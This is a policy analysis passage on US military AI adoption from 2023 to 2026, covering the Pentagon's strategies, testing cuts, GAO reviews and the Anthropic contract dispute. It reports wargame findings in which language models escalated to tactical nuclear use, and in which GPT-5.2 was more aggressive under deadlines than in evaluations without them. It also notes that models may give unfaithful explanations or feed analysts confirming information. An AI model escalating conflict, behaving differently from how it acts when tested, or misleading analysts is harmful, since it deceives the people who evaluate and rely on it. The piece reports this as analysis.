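Other critics argue that AI is too unreliable to be used in decisions about force. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, examine its use in deciding whether to go to war, rather than on the battlefield. Flournoy suggests one such use, having intelligence agencies build a language model from the speeches and writings of Chinese leaders and from American intelligence reports about them. Analysts could ask it when Xi would be willing to use force against Taiwan and how a crisis might unfold.

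In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, tested how language models behave as leaders in such a crisis. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of opposing nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model could announce one action and take another, with options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, the kind meant for the battlefield, but full strategic nuclear attacks were rare. Models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none gave in or withdrew. Threats provoked escalation more often than they made the opponent back down.

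GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games and much more aggressive in games with a stated deadline. An evaluator who had tried only the open-ended version would have underestimated how aggressive the model could be.

The experiment does not show that a model advising a real government would start a nuclear war. It included only 21 games, all of which Payne designed as nuclear crises, and the models had no human advisers and faced no real consequences. They may have treated the games as fiction. Companies have since released stronger models, which could behave differently. Flournoy wants AI kept out of nuclear command and proposes only that analysts consult the model of Xi.

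Even so, the results are a problem for that proposal. Flournoy requires that the model cite the sources behind its key judgments and not be prone to "hallucinations", which she defines as inexplicable inferences. A model could meet both conditions and still escalate much more readily than Xi, the man it imitates. Payne considers such simulations useful only if researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning. Xi has never fought a war over Taiwan, so researchers would have very little to calibrate against.

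Flournoy's best reply is that unreliability is a reason to test AI and limit its uses, as she recommends, and that commanders who reject AI still have to rely on tired people with incomplete information. This is convincing for tasks where someone can check the answer, such as finding tanks in satellite images, but much less so for forecasts of a leader's decisions. In a 2026 article for CNAS, Scharre also warns that a model might selectively give analysts information that confirms what they already believe about an enemy.

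The same article provides better support for Flournoy's claim that failures destroy trust. Scharre writes that after the Patriot air defense system's second friendly-fire incident in 2003, the US military effectively took it offline for the rest of the invasion of Iraq. The Army kept the system, but the loss of trust left American forces without it for part of the war.

### Who profits from faster adoption

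Some critics distrust the case for military AI because of the people and companies behind it. The companies will be paid even if the technology disappoints. Inkstick's *The NYT Op-Ed Page Just Published an AI Weapons Infomercial*, a response to a different article, describes earlier "miracle weapons" that cost too much and achieved too little, including the "electronic battlefield" of the Vietnam War and Ronald Reagan's promised missile shield.

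Flournoy discloses in the essay that she had advised Shield AI and was then advising Rhombus Power. She does not mention that she sat on the board of Booz Allen Hamilton, a large contractor that sells AI services to the Pentagon and whose chief executive also attended the Senate forum. Her consulting firm, WestExec, does not publish a list of its clients, so readers cannot tell which other companies might gain from her proposals. The lack of a list drew criticism in 2020, when she was a candidate for defense secretary. Senator Schumer's office identified her only by her role at CNAS in *Statements From The Ninth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, without naming WestExec.

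These interests are a good reason to check her examples, two of which involve products from companies she advised. Several of her proposals, such as flexible funding and faster purchasing, would also get public money to such companies sooner.

Flournoy's interests do not make her argument wrong. The researchers who studied the PLA's procurement requests also want the United States to move faster. Some of her recommendations, such as disclosing the sources of training data, would burden vendors. Biggs has an interest too, since his members could lose work to AI and contractors.

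People's views in this debate seem to correlate with their financial interests. At another of Schumer's forums on the same day, participants estimated the probability of an AI catastrophe. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Miller that those who answered zero "coincided almost perfectly" with those who had a financial interest. This could mean that financial interests influence people's views, or that people who are confident in a technology are more likely to invest in it or work on it. Either way, a Senate forum where people from the technology and defense industries far outnumbered the critics was a poor place to find out whether the country needs more military AI.

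### The 2026 calls to slow down

By 2026 some of the people calling for a slower pace worked at the companies that build the most capable AI. On July 28, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk supported the call. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed letting the government block risky training and making companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning it would let the companies shape the rules in their own favor.

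These calls weaken one of Flournoy's reasons for thinking that nobody can stop AI. She named commercial gain as a force too powerful to resist, yet the executives with the most to gain were asking for limits. They also think a government could enforce some, which is plausible because only a few companies can afford to train the leading models. But they turned to the government because no company wants to slow down while its rivals continue, which is the competitive pressure Flournoy described. Amodei also opposes a general pause. The proposals are evidence that governments might be able to slow frontier AI, but nobody has yet shown that China would cooperate.

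Proposals for AI companies to wait between models have less to do with how fast the Pentagon should adopt AI. A wait of two or three months would hardly matter to a military that, by Scharre's estimate, is five to 10 years behind the frontier. Meanwhile, the Pentagon could put existing models into service or spend longer testing them.

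## Has the Pentagon combined speed with safeguards since 2023?

The Pentagon uses AI far more widely than it did when Flournoy wrote her essay, but some of the safeguards she thought adoption would depend on have weakened. The Pentagon has cut the office that checks whether new weapons work, and by early 2026 it had filled only three of the 10 posts in the group that teaches its staff about responsible AI.

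### The strategies of 2023 and 2026

The Department of Defense's *Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy* (2023) came out in November, shortly after Flournoy's essay. It took much the same position, though it was not a reply to her, since officials had cleared the text in June. It ranks the department's needs as a pyramid, with good data at the bottom, analytics in the middle and responsible AI at the top. The department called sound testing "imperative" for responsible AI. It also wanted developers to deliver new software in hours or days, and planned to manage risk through continuous deployment rather than "flawless forecasting", so it expected to discover some problems by using the systems.

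Officials at the time saw no conflict between speed and safeguards. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary, said when she presented the strategy that "unsafe systems are ineffective systems", according to Joint Base San Antonio. Michael Horowitz, who held a policy post at the Pentagon, thinks it does not have to choose between speed and responsibility. In a talk reported by the Air Education and Training Command, he cited new strategies and the creation of the CDAO as signs of progress on adoption.

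On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a new strategy in a memo from the Department of War (2026), which told the armed forces to become "AI-first". Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", alignment being how well a system does what people intend. Among other things, he ordered officials to:

- put the latest commercial models into service within 30 days of their public release;
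- remove "blockers" to rapid fielding, among which he listed problems with testing and certification;
- set up a monthly board that can waive any requirement not written into statute;
- add "any lawful use" language to all contracts for AI services within 180 days.

As Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) points out, the memo does not mention ethical use of AI. It does have a section on "responsible AI", but Hegseth uses the term to mean models free of "ideological 'tuning'" and of vendors' limits on lawful military uses. He did not repeal the five ethical principles or the directive on autonomous weapons, but he ordered the CDAO to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the memo, which puts the principles in some doubt.

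Defense One notes that the two strategies also have much in common, since both promote rapid adoption of commercial models. The main difference is in what the department measures. Hegseth asked for monthly figures on how fast units deploy AI, and for measures of how much they use it and how it affects their missions. He did not ask for a count of errors or accidents in the published memo. Program managers therefore have a stronger reason to move quickly than to report problems.

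Hegseth also wrote that the American military already leads its adversaries in integrating AI. Flournoy urged speed because she feared the military was adopting AI too slowly. If Hegseth is right, the Pentagon has less reason to accept extra risk to move faster.

### Drones, chatbots and the war on Iran

Replicator, Flournoy's best example of speed, was supposed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems by August 2025 but missed that deadline. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2025) cites a former defense official who said the department had fielded only hundreds by then. Maher's *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline* (2025) reports that T.S. Allen, the program's former director, gave a similar figure but called it "mission accomplished". The exact number is classified, according to The Washington Times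 (2025). The program has since moved to a new group under Special Operations Command.

Five days before Flournoy's essay appeared, the military analyst Bill Greenwalt told a House hearing that the Pentagon's purchasing system was "simply not capable" of meeting Replicator's timelines, except in very limited circumstances. The result bears this out and supports Flournoy's complaint about procurement, even though she had offered the program as a reason for hope. A lack of money was not obviously the problem, since the Pentagon secured $200 million for Replicator in 2024 and asked for another $500 million for 2025, on top of $300 million it had sought to move from other programs.

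Software spread much faster. GenAI.mil, a platform that gives Pentagon staff access to commercial models such as Google's Gemini, had 80,000 users in December 2025 and 1.5 million by June 2026. The figures come from Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, reported in *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress* (2026). The department has a workforce of about 3.5 million. On May 1 it announced agreements with eight AI companies to put more tools on classified networks.

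The number of users doesn't show how useful the tools are. Fortune (2026) reports that Michael told an audience AI could draft a report to Congress in five hours instead of 200. This is the kind of administrative work where Lindsay expected military AI to do best. But Congress relies on these reports to oversee the Pentagon, so somebody still has to spend time checking them.

The war on Iran in 2026 was the largest test of AI in American combat planning. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets and used AI to combine intelligence, help rank targets and assemble strike packages, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026). In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026), Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Anthropic's model Claude through Palantir's Maven Smart System.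 They conclude that AI is now "at the heart of American warfighting".

That shows the US military can use AI in a major operation, but it is much weaker evidence for Flournoy's first-adopter advantage. The number of targets shows the scale of the bombing, but not how many targets AI proposed, how accurate its suggestions were or how many planners would have found without it. Iran was also a far weaker opponent than China, and the United States would probably have had the advantage in the air even without AI.

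### Staff, buying and money

Flournoy's proposals on purchasing have fared better than her proposals on staffing. In November 2025 Hegseth announced that "portfolio acquisition executives" would replace the officers who oversaw groups of weapons programs. Military Times (2026) quotes him as saying, "Speed to delivery is now our organizing principle." Flournoy wanted to reward buyers for speed, but she also wanted to train them as technology specialists, which the new structure does not do by itself.

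Hegseth's memo draws on money from the One Big Beautiful Bill, the 2025 tax and spending law, and on a "Joint Acceleration Reserve" that lets the department move money more freely during the year. This is close to the flexibility Flournoy asked for. Hegseth also promises the CDAO "enhanced resources", which she had said Congress was failing to provide.

Hegseth told every part of the department to use special hiring and pay powers for AI staff and to submit a talent plan within 60 days. The memo does not mention the digital service academy or the part-time digital reserve that Flournoy proposed, and Congress does not appear to have created the academy. The Pentagon has also had trouble defining and identifying its AI workforce. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) recommended that it assign someone to do this and set a timeline, but the Pentagon only partly agreed, according to GAO.

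A separate GAO review, *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), found that federal agencies, including the Pentagon, do not regularly collect and share what they learn from buying AI. Some officials across the government also had trouble getting technical experts to evaluate contractors' proposals. Faster buying makes both problems more serious, because officials who cannot judge a product themselves have less time to find an expert.

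### What happened to the testers

Cuts have most affected the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which independently judges whether new weapons work before troops receive them. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its authorized civilian positions from 126 to 30 and end contractor support within seven days. He expected this to save $300 million a year. By that September the office was back up to 45 positions, according to Military Times.

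The office's oversight list fell from 265 programs in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 for years. Some programs left for ordinary reasons, such as finished testing or cancellation. But staff told GAO that they each now handle more programs, some in fields they don't know well. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) concludes that the reductions limit the depth and breadth of the office's oversight.

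The cuts matter most for weapons the Pentagon buys quickly. As of February 2026, the office was overseeing 15 of about 110 programs on the "middle tier of acquisition", a route that skips many of the usual steps. Staff warned that the armed services could use this route to avoid legally required tests. The office also closed its directorate for emerging technologies, though it built up new units for cyber and space.

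GAO found a higher risk of faulty weapons reaching troops but did not identify any that had, and most of the programs are not AI projects. Still, Flournoy argued in 2020 that AI needed more testing and new kinds of tests, and the Pentagon has since cut its main independent testing office to well under half its former size.

The clearest evidence on AI itself comes from a GAO report of October 14, 2026. According to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), GAO surveyed 10 officials, each working on a different AI project. The projects included tools to identify targets and process surveillance. GAO compared the projects with six tenets for responsible AI from a 2021 Pentagon memo. The tenets cover matters such as oversight, verification and "real-time monitoring".

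Four of the 10 officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Six had identified risks in using their system in operations, which a team must do before it can reduce those risks. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets.

Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to show how common these problems are across the department, and some of the 10 were at an early stage. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets are guidance rather than rules. A project can ignore them without breaking any regulation. This is a weakness in the approach Flournoy favored, which leaves most of the guardrails to the department's own policy.

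Officials told GAO that they could do better with more access to people who know the guidelines. The Responsible AI Division, which helps teach the guidelines, has been allowed to employ 10 people since 2023. In February 2026 it had three, and GAO thought the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the other seven posts. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to address the shortage and define more clearly what the oversight office must do, but it had done neither by October 22.

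The CDAO, which had the job of turning ethical principles into tests, now has orders to act as a "Wartime CDAO" and rank projects by speed and impact. Its new name, the Super Intelligence Office, changes little. The renaming follows a September 2026 executive order that directs agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" and defines the new term as covering the same technology. Existing programs continue, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026).

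Critics think the Pentagon has put speed ahead of safeguards. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called the cuts to the testing office "reckless and damaging". Horowitz could fairly answer that the Pentagon made a bad choice it did not have to make. But Flournoy made a stronger claim, that speed would require guardrails, and the growth of GenAI.mil suggests that, at least for a time, it does not. Flournoy does not appear to have said publicly whether the 2026 strategy meets her conditions.

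### Can anyone fully understand a language model?

The large language models the Pentagon has since adopted could not meet one of Flournoy's safeguards. She wanted military AI to be "fully understood by its users and developers", and nobody fully understands these models. Developers write the training program, but training sets billions of numerical values that no person chooses, and nobody knows what most of them do. Researchers can trace some of the internal steps behind particular answers but cannot yet fully explain how a whole model works. Asking a model to explain an answer does not solve the problem, because its explanation may not match the process that produced the answer.

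The users know even less. An officer who reads a ranked list of targets in Maven might see which images and reports the list is based on. That helps the officer check the list, but it doesn't show why the model ranked one target above another.

If the Pentagon had taken Flournoy's definition literally, it could not have used Claude, Gemini or any similar model. A more realistic standard would be to know how often a system fails at a given task, and under what conditions. Armed forces already rely on this kind of evidence for people, whose brains nobody fully understands either. But gathering it takes a lot of testing, because a quick trial can miss a change in behavior like the one GPT-5.2 showed under a deadline in Payne's games. Hegseth's 30-day target leaves little time for this testing, and the testers would have to start again with each new model.

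### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's most serious conflict over guardrails has been with Anthropic, one of its own suppliers. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes a later court opinion. These terms conflicted with the "any lawful use" language that Hegseth ordered in January 2026. By then Pentagon leaders depended on the model. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports Michael's account of when they realized how indispensable Anthropic was and what losing access would mean.

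On February 24 Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company until February 27 to accept the new terms. AP's *Hegseth warns Anthropic to let the military use company's AI tech* (2026) reported that the company otherwise risked losing its contract. Anthropic refused on February 26.

On February 27 and March 3, President Trump and Hegseth went much further than canceling a contract. They designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, told all federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defense contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. On March 6 the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, so the military had to phase out a model it was using in the war on Iran.

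Anthropic sued in two courts, with different results. On August 27, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set the designation aside. Its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the government's record in support of its actions "slim".

On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on a parallel designation under a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The majority found "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk. According to Krumins (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, it held that weighing the risks of new technology was the secretary's responsibility. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to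 agree because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. In November the request was still pending and the ruling stood.

Two of the appeals judges had raised the problem of explainability. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Neomi Rao calling the model "a fundamental black box" and Judge Gregory Katsas calling it "unpredictable". Both descriptions apply equally to the other language models the Pentagon is installing. Anthropic differed from the other suppliers in that the government did not trust it, and that distrust grew out of the dispute over limits.

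Flournoy had proposed that the Pentagon hold its vendors to strict standards, for instance on data protection, whereas Anthropic, a vendor, was trying to hold the Pentagon to one. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, objects that the military cannot plan around a vendor that "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". This worry is reasonable, since few people would want a company to decide in the middle of a war which missions its software supports. Michael made a similar point, telling DefenseScoop "We want guardrails" but that companies would not set the military's rules.

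An "any lawful use" contract permits a great deal and largely leaves the Pentagon to restrain itself, because the department's limits on autonomous weapons are in a directive, which a defense secretary can rewrite. A vendor's limits can partly make up for this, but only while the Pentagon needs that vendor. About two months after it dropped Anthropic, the department announced its agreements with eight AI companies for "lawful operational use". A company that holds out alone can probably do little more than draw attention to the issue.

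### Would a serious failure stop adoption?

Flournoy predicted that the first serious failure of AI in battle would lead lawmakers to suspend or prohibit it. The war on Iran has not clearly tested that prediction. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can verify its results (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab has become part of this debate, but it would be the kind of failure Flournoy had in mind only if investigators showed that AI contributed to it.

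Proof that AI caused a disaster may be hard to get in any war. When software suggests a target, analysts review it and a commander approves it, the Pentagon can blame a mistake on old data or human error as easily as on the model. Lawmakers who cannot tell whether AI was the cause have less reason to suspend its use. In the best-known withdrawal of a military AI system so far, the executive branch dropped Claude over contract terms rather than an accident.

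Congress has other ways to act. Courtney (2026) notes in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that the 2026 defense act already contains binding requirements. Hegseth's board cannot waive them because they are statute. For the 2027 defense bill, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urges lawmakers to add "robust guardrails" on safety, ethics and legal obligations. GAO has raised the narrower option of writing the fast-track programs explicitly into the testing office's legal authority. That would close the route around testing that the office's staff had warned about.
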